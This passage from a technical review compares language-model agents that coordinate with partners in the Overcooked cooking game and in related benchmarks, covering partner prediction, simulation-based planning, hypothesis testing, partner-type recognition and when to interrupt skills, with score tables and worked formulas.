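No fixed rule determines how the correction changes the model's predictions. A line of text saying Bob fetched an onion might lead the model to predict that he will fetch more, or it might have no effect. In Bayesian Delegation, by contrast, a surprising step changes the odds by a factor that one can calculate in advance. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the predictions were right, with or without corrections, so it is hard to tell whether belief revision improved them.

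### The scores from 2023

Zhang and colleagues ran the main experiments between June and August 2023 with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI later scheduled for retirement in June 2024. The scores therefore reflect how one old model performed with this design.

The researchers compared ProAgent with five kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning. One was trained through self-play and another through population-based training, which repeatedly alters the agents in a group and keeps the promising ones. The other three were trained with newer methods designed to make agents cooperate more robustly with unfamiliar partners: Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) and COLE.

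The six algorithms make 36 pairings in each layout, counting each seat order separately and including self-pairings. Zhang and colleagues ran five episodes per pairing, according to the published paper. The first version gives ten but has the same scores. The averages below leave out self-pairings.

| Layout | ProAgent as first player | Best trained agent as first player | ProAgent as second player | Best trained agent as second player |
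|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 197.3 | 196.3 (FCP) | 194.2 | 196.0 (FCP) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 228.7 | 201.3 (COLE) | 229.8 | 184.0 (MEP) |
| Coordination Ring | 175.3 | 168.8 (COLE) | 183.0 | 159.3 (MEP) |
| Forced Coordination | 49.7 | 44.7 (FCP) | 31.0 | 61.7 (population-based training) |
| Counter Circuit | 126.3 | 95.5 (COLE) | 128.5 | 100.8 (COLE) |

ProAgent has the highest score in eight of the ten comparisons. This is a strong result for a general-purpose model with no training on the game, because the rival agents had trained on it for a long time.

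The margins are less certain than the averages alone suggest. In Counter Circuit, ProAgent leads by 31 points as first player, or about one and a half soups, and the two averages have spreads of 32 and 25 points. These spreads are standard errors according to the published table, but standard deviations according to the appendix to the first version. If they are standard errors, the lead is smaller than its uncertainty. ProAgent also leads by a similar amount as second player, which is some evidence that the lead is real.

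The agents' averages also cover slightly different partners, with ProAgent's covering the five trained agents and each trained agent's covering the other four and ProAgent.

With human proxies as partners, ProAgent did better than the trained agents in four of the five layouts, and on average it beat COLE, the strongest of them, by more than 10%. ProAgent's starting position made little difference to its score, while the trained agents' scores depended heavily on which side they played, particularly in the asymmetric kitchens.

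ProAgent did worst in Forced Coordination. As second player it averaged about one and a half soups per episode, half the score of the agent from population-based training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the trained partners' conventions. Two FCP agents playing together always pass onions over the first counter and plates over the third, and two MEP agents use only the first counter. When an FCP agent played with ProAgent, it stopped putting onions in the pots for no apparent reason.

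ProAgent's list of skills may be part of the problem. The skill for putting something on a counter doesn't let the model choose the counter, so the controller chooses one. Even if the model had inferred that its partner expected onions on the first counter, it could not have acted on this.

### What the stated intention added

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of it in Cramped Room.

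| What the model writes before its plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| An analysis of the scene | 184 |
| An analysis and the partner's intention | 204 |

Most of the gain comes from the analysis. This fits the general finding that language models do better with chain-of-thought prompting, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Stating the partner's intention adds another 20 points, or one soup, per episode.

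However, the main experiments used the prompt that asks for an analysis but not for the partner's intention. The paper mentions this in one sentence, and the instructions for Zhang and colleagues' code confirm it. All of ProAgent's scores with the trained agents therefore come from a model that didn't have to predict what its partner would do. The experiments didn't use belief revision either, because the corrections are added to the prompt only when it also asks for an intention. The model saw at most one earlier exchange from memory.

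The model may still have considered its partner, since the description includes what the partner is holding and an analysis can use that without a separate line for the intention. In the worked examples, the analysis covers both players. But the headline scores can't show that stating the partner's intention helps, so the direct evidence for that is the 20 points in Cramped Room.

That 20-point difference is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues give no measure of spread for this comparison. The analysis-only prompt scored 184 here and 194 to 197 in the main experiments in the same kitchen, so a change in test conditions shifted the score by at least half as much as the stated intention did. The extra line also gives the model more room to reason before it plans, which might help whatever the line is about. One competent cook can score alone in Cramped Room, so a test in Forced Coordination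 would have been more informative about whether predicting the partner helps.

The verifier had a clearer effect. When Zhang and colleagues removed it and let the model plan without feedback, the success rate over 100 steps fell to 20%. They don't give the rate with the verifier, but at 20% the agent would get little cooking done. GPT-3.5 evidently had trouble keeping track of what its own agent could do, which is easier than working out what its partner intended.

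### No probabilities and few updates

Even the fullest version of ProAgent names one intention for the partner and attaches no probability to it. For example, when soup is cooking and the partner's hands are empty, the model may output "pick up a plate" whether that prediction is well supported or close to a guess. If the output included a probability, an agent could respond to a low one by choosing a job that would be useful whether or not the partner fetched a plate, or by watching the partner for another step before committing.

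Without probabilities, ProAgent also has no natural way to accumulate evidence about its partner. If a partner has fetched the plate early for each of the last five soups, its behavior on the sixth should be fairly predictable. Bayesian inference over types of partner would capture this. ProAgent can do so only if the prompt includes the earlier soups and the model detects the pattern, but with a memory of one exchange, the prompt does not include them.

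Goel and colleagues, who use ProAgent as a baseline for their own agent, describe it as a planner "without online belief revision". The original paper includes a mechanism of that name, but it was off in the main experiments, so the description fits them. Even with the mechanism on, ProAgent keeps a written record of its mistakes and has no explicit belief to update.

ProAgent is also limited by when it consults the model, which is mainly when a skill ends or fails. If the partner changes its plan during the agent's skill, the agent carries on until the skill is over. For a skill that takes eight steps, with the change equally likely at any point, the average delay is about four steps, long enough for both cooks to walk to the plates.

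### Correcting the choice of skill

If a model often chooses impossible skills, one remedy is to score its choices before acting on them. *CausalPlan* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2025) adds this step to ProAgent. The paper focuses on smaller models that anyone can download and run, which more often make mistakes such as trying to put an onion in the pot before picking one up, or inventing a skill that isn't on the list.

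In the first stage of CausalPlan, Nguyen and colleagues recorded an MEP agent playing for 200,000 time steps and trained a network to predict its next skill from its previous skill and the state of the kitchen. The network learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each link between a feature and a skill. They interpret this weight as the probability that the feature influences the choice of skill. In Cramped Room, the link from "pot has two onions" to "put an onion in the pot" has a weight of 0.9.

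During play, the language model proposes several skills, each with a probability $p_a$. CausalPlan adds up the weights of the links from whatever is currently true to get a score $p_c$ for each skill, and combines the two:

$$p_f = \gamma\, p_a + (1 - \gamma)\, p_c.$$

CausalPlan then applies a softmax to the results and samples a skill from the resulting probabilities. $\gamma$ sets how much it relies on the language model, and values around 0.5 to 0.7 worked best. If the model proposes no valid skill, CausalPlan uses the skill with the highest $p_c$.

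For example, suppose the agent has just picked up an onion and the pot has two. The model gives a probability of 0.3 to putting the onion in the pot and 0.7 to leaving it on a counter. Having just picked up an onion adds 0.6 to the score for the pot and 0.5 to the score for the counter, and the two onions add another 0.9 to the pot. With $\gamma = 0.5$, and counting only these links, the combined values are

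$$0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.9 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.6.$$

After the softmax, the agent puts the onion in the pot with probability 0.57 instead of 0.3.

Nguyen and colleagues tested four models in the second player's seat, with the same five kinds of trained agent as partners. The table averages their scores over the five layouts. Zhang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 scores from the same seat average 153. (Nguyen and colleagues' main text attributes those scores to GPT-4, which their appendix corrects.)

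| Model | ProAgent's design alone | With CausalPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 76 | 89 |
| Llama-8B | 89 | 103 |
| Qwen-14B | 96 | 125 |
| Llama-70B | 128 | 151 |

All four models improve with CausalPlan, and the left-hand column also shows how much ProAgent depends on the model it uses. With human proxies as partners, Llama-70B scored about 30% more with CausalPlan than without it. But CausalPlan also increased the computing time for a 400-step episode with Llama-70B from 40 minutes to about 68.

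A good part of CausalPlan's improvement seems to depend on having a skilled player to learn from. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests in Cramped Room, Llama-8B scored 111 without CausalPlan and 151 with links learned from the MEP agent's play. With links learned from recordings of its own play, it scored 125, with a large spread. The MEP agent had trained on the game, so relying on it gives up some of the original appeal of ProAgent, which needed no training.

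CausalPlan also does little to infer what the partner intends. Its features include what the partner is holding, so in principle it could learn to favour complementary jobs. But training used only the agent's own previous skill, because including the partner's would have made the links harder to learn. Nguyen and colleagues found several of the links from the partner's state hard to interpret and thought some might be irrelevant.

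The results in Forced Coordination, the kitchen where neither cook can score without the other, fit this. The gains there range from 0 to 7 points, about a third of a soup, compared with 20 to 45 points in Cramped Room.

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) later tested both designs in all five layouts, from both seats, and found much less difference between them. CausalPlan scored higher in eight of the ten cases, but its average lead over all ten was only about 2 points. If the language model in that test seldom proposed impossible skills, CausalPlan would have had little to correct.

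## Learning a partner's habits during play

In its main experiments, ProAgent saw at most one earlier exchange, so it had little chance of learning that a partner always fetches the plate early. An agent with a longer record of play could learn this through in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

Three agents use a record of the partner's behavior in different ways. DTPAgent predicts the partner's next action from it and simulates what would follow. Hypothetical Minds uses it to test written guesses about the partner's strategy. ReCollab compares the first few seconds of play with recordings of known partners.

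### Simulating before acting

In *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) present DTPAgent, which uses a planning method that chess programs also use. Before each move, the agent simulates what could happen after each action it might take. Unlike a chess program, it doesn't know the rules exactly and can't assume that the other player plays well, so it uses two copies of a language model to predict how the game and its partner will respond.

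The first copy, the partner model, receives a description of the kitchen and examples of what the partner did in earlier situations, and predicts the partner's next action. The second, the world model, receives the state, both players' actions and examples, and predicts the next state and the reward. Ordinary code translates between the game and the text.

The examples come from a buffer that starts out empty. After every real time step, the agent adds the state, both actions, the reward and the next state. Suppose soup is cooking and the partner's hands are empty. If the buffer holds two similar moments, and the partner walked to the plates both times, the partner model will probably predict a step towards the plates. In the simulations that follow, the agent gains little from fetching a plate itself.

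To choose an action, DTPAgent does the following:

1. It takes one of its legal actions and starts a simulated future with it.
2. It retrieves examples from the buffer and asks the partner model what the partner will do.
3. It retrieves more examples and asks the world model for the next state and reward.
4. It picks its own next simulated action at random and goes back to step 2, until the simulated episode ends.
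5. It runs ten such futures for each legal action and records the best total reward among the ten.
6. It performs the action with the highest recorded value, adds the real outcome to the buffer, and starts again from the new state.

In symbols, the value of action $a$ in state $s_t$ is

$$Q(s_t, a) = \max_{m = 1, \dots, M}\; \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, \hat r_{m,k},$$

where $M$ is the number of simulated futures, $T$ is the length of the episode and $\hat r_{m,k}$ is the reward that the world model predicts at step $k$ of future $m$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can make later rewards count for less.

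### How well it predicts the partner

Jing and colleagues ran most of their tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and used human proxies as partners. They also tried two simpler ways of predicting the partner's actions: guessing at random, and copying what the partner did in the most similar past case in the buffer. The table shows how often each method was right.

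| Layout | Language model | Copying the most similar case | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 53% | 21% | 17% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 62% | 18% | 16% |
| Coordination Ring | 50% | 22% | 17% |
| Forced Coordination | 52% | 24% | 18% |
| Counter Circuit | 59% | 14% | 16% |

The language model is right about three times as often as a random guess. Copying does surprisingly badly: it barely beats chance and falls below it in Counter Circuit. It should work fairly well if the partner had strong habits and the search found the right moments. So a single retrieved case contains little information about what this partner will do next.

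The language model may do better because it combines several examples, or because it can already predict what a sensible cook would do without them. Jing and colleagues didn't test it with no examples or with examples from a different partner, which could help tell these explanations apart. They also didn't test a rule that repeats the partner's last action, which could do well while the partner is walking in a straight line. The accuracy figures are good evidence that a 7B model can predict a human-like cook, but weak evidence that it learns a particular cook's habits.

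Larger models have trouble with this kind of prediction too. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) tests language models that plan for a robot and its human partner, each of which has to predict the other's next action. In one condition, Gemini got the type of action right only about half the time. The main difficulty was predicting details, such as which object the partner would use. The paper also suggests that some models predict a partner's action by working out what they would do themselves. That would work for a partner who plays like the model, but it involves no learning about the partner.

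It is also unclear how much play DTPAgent needs. In the pseudocode, the buffer is empty only at the start of the first episode and carries over after that, so later episodes begin with a long record. Jing and colleagues report only average accuracies and don't break them down by how much the agent had seen.

The world model does better than the partner model. Its error, a weighted count of the changes needed to turn the predicted state and reward into the real ones, averages between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 1.0 to 2.7 for copying a similar case and 2.5 to 3.8 for a random prediction. The world model's task is easier because the kitchen's rules are the same whoever the partner is. In Overcooked, the game's own code could make these predictions without error, but Jing and colleagues use a language model so that the method doesn't need a hand-built simulator for each new task.

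Mistakes add up over a long simulation. If each prediction of the partner's action has a 55% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row right is about 1 in 400. The simulation can still be useful if the partner takes a slightly different route to the same plate. But 100 steps ahead, it shows what a plausible cook might do rather than what this particular partner will do.

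### The scores

The next table gives DTPAgent's scores with human proxies, each averaged over 50 episodes. The ranges cover five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Layout | First player, Qwen | First player, all five models | Second player, Qwen | Second player, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 169 | 150–169 | 172 | 160–172 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 219 | 200–219 | 206 | 162–206 |
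| Coordination Ring | 98 | 93–105 | 132 | 118–134 |
| Forced Coordination | 108 | 84–108 | 54 | 44–62 |
| Counter Circuit | 117 | 114–122 | 120 | 109–121 |

The choice of model makes little difference in most rows, so the method doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Qwen. DTPAgent generally scored higher than the agents trained by reinforcement learning, whether its partners were human proxies or the other agents. Its lead was large when it played first in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone.

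DTPAgent also generally beat ProAgent when both ran on the same 7B model. Nguyen and colleagues found that ProAgent performs much worse with small models. The comparison therefore supports using simulation to improve a small model's performance, but it doesn't show how DTPAgent would compare with ProAgent on a much larger one.

When Jing and colleagues replaced the partner model with random guesses, scores dropped considerably. This is more direct evidence that predicting the partner matters than the 20 points ProAgent gained in Cramped Room from stating an intention. However, a simulated partner that acts at random almost never helps to cook, so the simulations would mislead the agent about any competent partner. A fairer control would simulate a competent cook with no particular habits. If the agent scored as well with this control as with the partner model, then its record of this partner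 would not be improving its score.

Scores also generally rose as Jing and colleagues increased the number of simulated futures per action from 1 to 3, 5, 10 and 20, though the gains varied between kitchens.

### Lucky futures and the number of calls

The agent takes the best of ten simulated futures rather than their average because its own moves in them are random. Most random sequences of moves achieve nothing, so an average would mostly reflect how bad random play is. Because the agent will get to choose its later moves, the best sequence it has found is a better guide to what it could achieve.

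The agent can't choose its partner's moves, so ideally it would look for its own best moves while averaging over what the partner might do. The formula instead takes the maximum over everything at once, including lucky guesses about the partner and rewards that the world model predicted by mistake.

For example, suppose a soup is worth 20 points and the agent can leave an onion on either of two counters. The partner takes the onion and the team delivers a soup in nine futures out of ten if the agent uses the first counter, but in only one out of ten if it uses the second. The average returns are 18 points and 2 points. If the agent instead values each action by the best of ten simulated futures, the second counter has a 65% chance ($1 - 0.9^{10}$) of at least one future with a soup. Both actions therefore usually have a value of 20, apart from discounting, and the agent can't tell which is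 better.

With 20 simulations, that chance rises to 88%. More simulation makes this mistake more common, but it also helps the agent find good sequences of its own moves. Scores rose with more simulation, so the benefit probably outweighed the harm up to 20 simulations. Still, an agent that plans around the most helpful thing its partner might do has much the same weakness as Carroll and colleagues' agents, which expected a perfect partner.

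The other problem is cost. Each simulated step takes two model calls, one for the partner and one for the world. With $|A|$ legal actions, the agent needs

$$2 \times |A| \times M \times (T - t)$$

calls to make the decision at time $t$. Jing and colleagues don't give the length of their episodes. At the usual 400 steps, with six actions and ten futures, the first decision takes 48,000 calls. Adding up all 400 decisions gives about 9.6 million calls per episode.

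Making an episode's calls one after another, at a tenth of a second each, would take 11 days. The agent could run its 60 futures in parallel, but the steps within each future must run in order, so an episode would still take about four and a half hours. The tests with human proxies covered 50 episodes for each combination of five kitchens and two seats, or almost five billion calls for a single model.

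The experiments therefore probably needed fewer calls than the pseudocode implies. The simulations may have stopped early, or the six "actions" may have been skills, such as fetching an onion. If a skill takes about eight steps, an episode has about 50 decisions and needs roughly 150,000 calls. Skills would also explain how random futures could contain any soups, because a cook who picks primitive actions at random would hardly ever make one. The accuracy of random guessing, about one in six, is consistent with both skills and primitive actions. If the actions were skills, the 50 to 62% accuracy would also refer to skills.

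Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the computation is expensive. They suggest reusing earlier model outputs and abandoning unpromising futures early.

### Writing down a theory of the partner

In *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the language model writes a short hypothesis about the partner's strategy, for example that the partner specialises in fetching plates. The agent then checks the hypothesis against what the partner does next. This is similar to Bayesian inference, except that nobody has to list the hypotheses in advance.

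In the cooking game, the process runs each time someone delivers a dish. Hand-written code turns the partner's behaviour into a list of events, such as "picked up a tomato" or "delivered cooked soup". The model reads the list and writes a new hypothesis. It then uses the new hypothesis and up to five of the best older ones to predict what the partner will do next. After the next delivery, another model call checks whether each prediction came true.

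Every hypothesis has a value $V$ that starts at 0. After each prediction, the agent updates it by

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V),$$

where $r$ is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. A hypothesis counts as validated once its value reaches 0.7. Four correct predictions in a row take it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so the fourth one validates it. A single wrong prediction then brings it down to 0.23, and it needs three more correct ones to recover. In the long run, a hypothesis has to be right about 85% of the time for its average value to stay at 0.7.

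As long as the agent has a validated hypothesis, it plans with that hypothesis and writes no new ones. Until it has one, it plans with its latest hypothesis, tested or not. It therefore starts adapting after the first dish, but based on a guess. It can have a validated hypothesis after the fifth dish at the earliest, which would be halfway through a standard Overcooked episode with ten soups.

Predictions are also easy to confirm in the cooking task. A partner does many things between two deliveries, and the model only has to decide whether the prediction matches the observed behaviour. For example, a prediction that the partner will pick up a tomato would come true in most rounds with any competent cook. A vague hypothesis could therefore be validated without helping the agent choose between jobs.

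### Cooking compared with competing

Cross and colleagues tested the agent, running on GPT-4, in Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer games. Its cooking game resembles Asymmetric Advantages, with tomatoes instead of onions, but each cook sees only a small area around itself. The table compares Hypothetical Minds with the best of five other agents. The scores are averages over five episodes, with standard errors.

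| Partner | Hypothetical Minds | Best other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 628 ± 35 | 403 ± 70 (PlanReAct) |
| Semi-skilled | 499 ± 78 | 456 ± 56 (PlanReAct) |
| Never moves | 427 ± 43 | 398 ± 34 (Reflexion) |

With the skilled partner, the method leads by about 11 dishes, or nearly three standard errors. Its other two leads are only about half a standard error each, so they could easily be due to chance. It makes sense that the method would help most when the partner has something to contribute, since a partner who never moves gives it only one habit to learn.

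It is less clear that the hypotheses caused Hypothetical Minds' lead. PlanReAct also writes a high-level plan and breaks it into steps, and Cross and colleagues describe the hypothesis module as the only difference between the two agents. But their appendix adds that in the cooking game, Hypothetical Minds also reviewed its own failed actions to avoid repeating them. Reflexion does this too, but PlanReAct, as they describe it, does not. No agent in the comparison had planning and self-review but no hypotheses. Some of the other language-model agents lost time trying to add tomatoes to full pots, the kind of error that self-review should fix.

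The evidence is much stronger in the competitive games. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where players collect items and then duel, Hypothetical Minds did best against all nine kinds of opponent. Against one that always plays paper, it scored 59.6, while the next best agent scored 13.2. Its rewards were around zero or negative before it had a validated hypothesis and consistently high afterwards. Cross and colleagues removed parts of the module in this game and found that testing the hypotheses improved the results.

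Rock-paper-scissors suits Hypothetical Minds because each duel produces one clear observation, and a player who expects paper knows to play scissors. In a cooking task, an agent that learns its partner tends to fetch plates still has to work out how and when to respond. Cross and colleagues didn't repeat the removal tests in the kitchen, so the competitive results don't show whether the hypotheses help there. In the harder kitchens that Goel and colleagues used in 2026, Hypothetical Minds scored about the same as ProAgent.

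### Recognising a type of partner

In *ReCoLLAB*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) use the language model only to identify which of five types of partner the agent is playing with. They trained one partner of each type. One was given extra rewards for filling pots, one for picking up plates, one for serving and one for a mixture of these, while the default partner had no extra rewards. For each partner, they also trained an agent to play well with it. *ReCoLLAB* therefore avoids retraining during play, but it requires a lot of training beforehand in the same kitchen.

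For the first 20 steps of an episode, ReCollab plays as if it had the default partner. Meanwhile, it records up to 20 statistics about its actual partner, such as how long the partner stays near the plates or the serving window. Wallace and colleagues chose the statistics that best distinguish the partner types. ReCollab turns these statistics into a short description and finds the five most similar descriptions in a database of labelled recordings. GPT-5 then uses the new description, the typical statistics for each type and the five examples to classify the partner. ReCollab uses the policy trained for that type for the remaining 380 steps.

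The table gives the share of partners each method identified correctly, followed by the average score. PLASTIC is an older Bayesian method for recognising teammates, and logistic regression is a simple classifier that uses the same statistics as ReCollab.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the type at the start | 188 | 272 | 188 |
| Always assumes the default type | 46 | 190 | 44 |
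| Logistic regression | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
| PLASTIC | 81%, 119 | 69%, 201 | 58%, 134 |
| GPT-5 without examples | 66%, 103 | 39%, 150 | 35%, 66 |
| ReCollab | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |

ReCollab identifies partners well, but it needs labelled examples to do so. Without them, GPT-5 is right only about a third of the time in the Coordination Ring kitchen. Wallace and colleagues also varied the number of examples there from 1 to 10 and found little difference, so GPT-5 may mostly be copying the label of the closest match. The obvious comparison is a program that does only that, but they didn't include one.

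ReCollab shows no clear scoring advantage over the simpler methods. Averaged over the three kitchens, ReCollab scores 150, PLASTIC 151 and logistic regression 157, and each result varies by 10 to 40 points between runs. In Asymmetric Advantages, ReCollab is more accurate than the other two methods but scores lower than both, and slightly lower than the agent that always assumes the default type.

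The first two rows show that knowing the partner's type helps. But in Coordination Ring, ReCollab identifies the type correctly 96% of the time and still scores 42 points less than the agent that was told the type at the start. Twenty steps of lost cooking would account for only about 9 of those points. Wallace and colleagues suggest that playing the wrong way for a while can leave the pair in a bad pattern that is hard to escape.

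They also tried observation periods of 5, 10, 40 and 80 steps in Coordination Ring. After 5 steps, identification was little better than chance. Twenty steps gave the best accuracy and score. They used the same 20 steps in their main experiments, so the result for that kitchen may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

The test used the same five partners that had produced the recordings, so in each new episode ReCollab had to recognise a partner it had seen before. This is easier than working with a stranger, and the results don't show what happens when a partner fits none of the types.

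### Three kinds of record

| | DTPAgent | Hypothetical Minds | ReCollab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores about partners | Every step so far, with the partner's action | A list of events and a few scored hypotheses | Labelled recordings of five known partners |
| When it first adapts | As soon as the buffer holds a useful example | After the first dish | At step 20 |
| When it can change its mind | Every step | After each dish | Never within an episode |
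| Likely failure | Plans around a lucky guess about the partner | Accepts a hypothesis too vague to be useful | Picks the nearest type for an unfamiliar partner and keeps it |

Suppose a partner fetches every plate for the first 200 steps and then leaves the plates to the agent. ReCollab keeps the policy it chose at step 20. Hypothetical Minds may detect the change when its prediction fails at the next delivery, but that delivery may be delayed if each cook waits for the other to fetch the plate. DTPAgent adds the new behaviour to its buffer immediately, but it retrieves examples from the whole buffer, and nothing in its pseudocode favours recent ones. Its partner model could therefore keep receiving examples of the old habit long after the partner has dropped it.

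## Changing plan when the partner changes

An agent that detects a change in its partner still has to act on it. If the partner stops fetching plates while the agent is heading for the onions, predicting the partner more accurately earns the agent no points until it turns around and gets a plate.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, keep these two abilities apart. They use "literal theory of mind" for predicting what another agent will do and "functional theory of mind" for adapting to it. They measure prediction by how often it is right, and adaptation by regret, the reward an agent misses by not playing the best response to the partner it actually has:

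$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^* - r_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's reward in round $t$, and $r_t^*$ is what the best response would have earned.

### Good predictions, bad moves

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, so random play has a regret of about 1 per round. The largest Llama 2 model predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves, but its regret was 0.97, about the same as random play. If it had played the move that beats the one it predicted each round, its regret would have been 0.05.

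Llama 3 still did poorly when the researchers gave it the opponent's actual next move. Its regret was 0.24, about three times that of a simple program that learns from a table of past results. The model had made its predictions and its moves in response to separate prompts, so it may not have had the prediction available when it moved, but that can't fully explain the problem.

Newer models show a less regular pattern. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07 against the repetitive opponent, although it predicted just 64% of the moves. Against an opponent that reacts to the agent's previous move, its regret rose to 0.91.

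*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven frontier models household tasks in which each agent has private information and can send only a few messages. On the harder tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, but on average the models correctly answered 45% of questions about what the other agents knew. These results may exaggerate the gap between knowing and acting, because the generator of the hard tasks worked mostly from examples that such models had failed. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro completed 39% of its attempts and correctly answered only 28% of the questions.

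*Observe, Share, or Predict?* tests a setting closer to cooking without messages, because its agents cannot tell each other their plans. Asking a model to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. Showing the model what its partner was currently doing reduced wasted effort for all four models.

### When to drop a skill

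A cooking agent is usually halfway through a skill when its partner changes course, so it has to decide whether to abandon that skill as well as what to do next. The first decision doesn't arise in rock-paper-scissors, where players choose afresh every round.

Sutton, Singh and colleagues, in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, studied how an agent with a set of ready-made controllers can gain by switching flexibly between them. If the agent knew the exact value of every controller and could reconsider without using time or computation, checking at every step would never hurt, because it could always carry on with its current one. In practice its estimates are noisy, and a cook that turns round at every small change in its partner's path won't deliver any dishes. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) describes a 1991 experiment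 in which "bold" agents, which never reconsidered, did better in fairly static surroundings, while "cautious" agents, which reconsidered before every step, did better where things changed quickly.

A change of plan can also disrupt the partner. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) concludes from a mathematical model of plan repair that if replanning were free, the only reason to keep a plan would be that others depend on it. Without messages, a cooking partner does depend on the agent's plan, because it infers that plan from the agent's movements.

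Language models seem to stick with their plans too readily. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), web-browsing agents often continued with "stale assumptions" even after the user had explicitly changed the request. In Overcooked, the agent has to notice the change in its partner without being told.

### How BayesBeliefAgent decides

Goel and colleagues built BayesBeliefAgent to interrupt its current skill only when the partner's behaviour contradicts its beliefs about the partner. A language model chooses the agent's skills, as in ProAgent, and ordinary code tracks the partner and decides when to interrupt.

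The code keeps a posterior over what the partner is doing. Goel and colleagues call the hypotheses "skills", but the version given to the language model lists six broad roles: preparing meat or mushrooms, preparing rice, dealing with plates, assembling dishes, serving, and passing things on. Each role covers several of the 27 skills the agents can perform.

The prior comes from the skills the partner has already finished in this episode. If $C(\psi)$ is the number of times it has finished skill $\psi$, then

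$$b(\psi) = \frac{C(\psi) + 1}{\sum_{\psi'} \big(C(\psi') + 1\big)}.$$

Suppose the partner has finished 20 plate jobs and 2 rice jobs. With six roles, the prior is 21/28, or 0.75, for plates, 0.11 for rice and 0.04 for each of the others. This prior gives more weight to the roles the partner has filled most often, whereas Bayesian Delegation's prior gives more weight to whatever the team can finish soonest.

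The agent then updates the posterior by Bayes' rule after each new action by the partner. Like HAICA, it uses its own controller as a model of the partner, calculating how likely that controller would be to take the same action if it were performing each skill. Goel and colleagues leave out steps on which the partner stands still, and give less weight to putting an object down, which fits several skills.

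Before each update, the agent also tests whether the partner's recent actions still fit its current best guess, $\hat\psi$. It multiplies their probabilities under that guess,

$$\ell_t = \prod_{l} P(a_l \mid \hat\psi),$$

and counts a result below 0.04 as a contradiction. The product covers at most the last ten steps and starts again when the partner visibly finishes a skill. A contradiction leads to an interruption only if four other conditions hold:

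- The best guess has stayed the same for at least three updates.
- Its probability is at least 0.65.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill.
- The six-step pause after the last interruption is over.

If any of these fails, the agent carries on until its skill finishes, becomes impossible or runs out of time, normally after 30 steps.

### One interruption

The agent has left the plates to the partner that has done 20 plate jobs, and is on its way to fetch rice. The partner starts a new job and takes three steps along a path that leads to both the dirty plates and the rice. Each step has probability 0.9 whether the partner is going for plates or rice. Suppose these steps practically rule out the other four roles, so the agent assigns probability 0.875 to plates and 0.125 to rice.

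On its fourth step, the partner turns towards the rice. The agent's own controller would make that move with probability 0.03 if it were going for a plate, and 0.8 if it were going for rice. The agent's current best guess is that the partner is going for a plate, which gives the four steps together a probability of $0.9^3 \times 0.03 \approx 0.02$. This is below the threshold of 0.04, and the other conditions also hold, so the agent drops its skill.

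Only then does it update its beliefs, which gives

$$P(\text{rice}) = \frac{0.125 \times 0.8}{0.125 \times 0.8 + 0.875 \times 0.03} \approx 0.79.$$

The agent has to run the test before the update. After the update, its best guess is rice, and the same four steps have probability $0.9^3 \times 0.8 \approx 0.58$ under that guess. If the agent ran the test then, it would find nothing unusual and keep walking to the rice, even though its guess about its partner was now correct.

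Next, the code sends the language model a description of the kitchen, the new beliefs and the skills the agent could start from its current position. The prompt also suggests roles that complement the partner's. If the model chooses to fetch a dirty plate, for example, the agent sets off for it in the same time step.

The test doesn't consider the agent's own skill, so it can interrupt a skill that is still useful. The language model can then choose that skill again. It is more worrying that the test can fail to interrupt a skill that is no longer useful. When the partner visibly finishes a job, the agent resets its beliefs to the prior. If the prior is fairly even, the beliefs can then settle on the partner's next job without any contradiction. The agent may become confident that both cooks are fetching rice, yet continue fetching it.

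Under the formula, a long run of ordinary steps also counts as evidence of change. If each expected step had probability 0.7, ten in a row would have a joint probability of 0.03 and count as a contradiction. The agent rarely interrupts itself in the experiments, so probably either its controller's probabilities are closer to 1 or the other conditions block most of these false alarms.

### The burrito kitchen

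Goel and colleagues tested the agent in Burrito, a more complicated version of Overcooked. A steak burrito needs a tortilla, boiled rice, a clean plate, and meat that a cook has chopped and then grilled. There is also a mushroom version. Cooks have to wash dirty plates, and food left on the heat too long catches fire. An episode lasts 2400 steps, six times the usual length.

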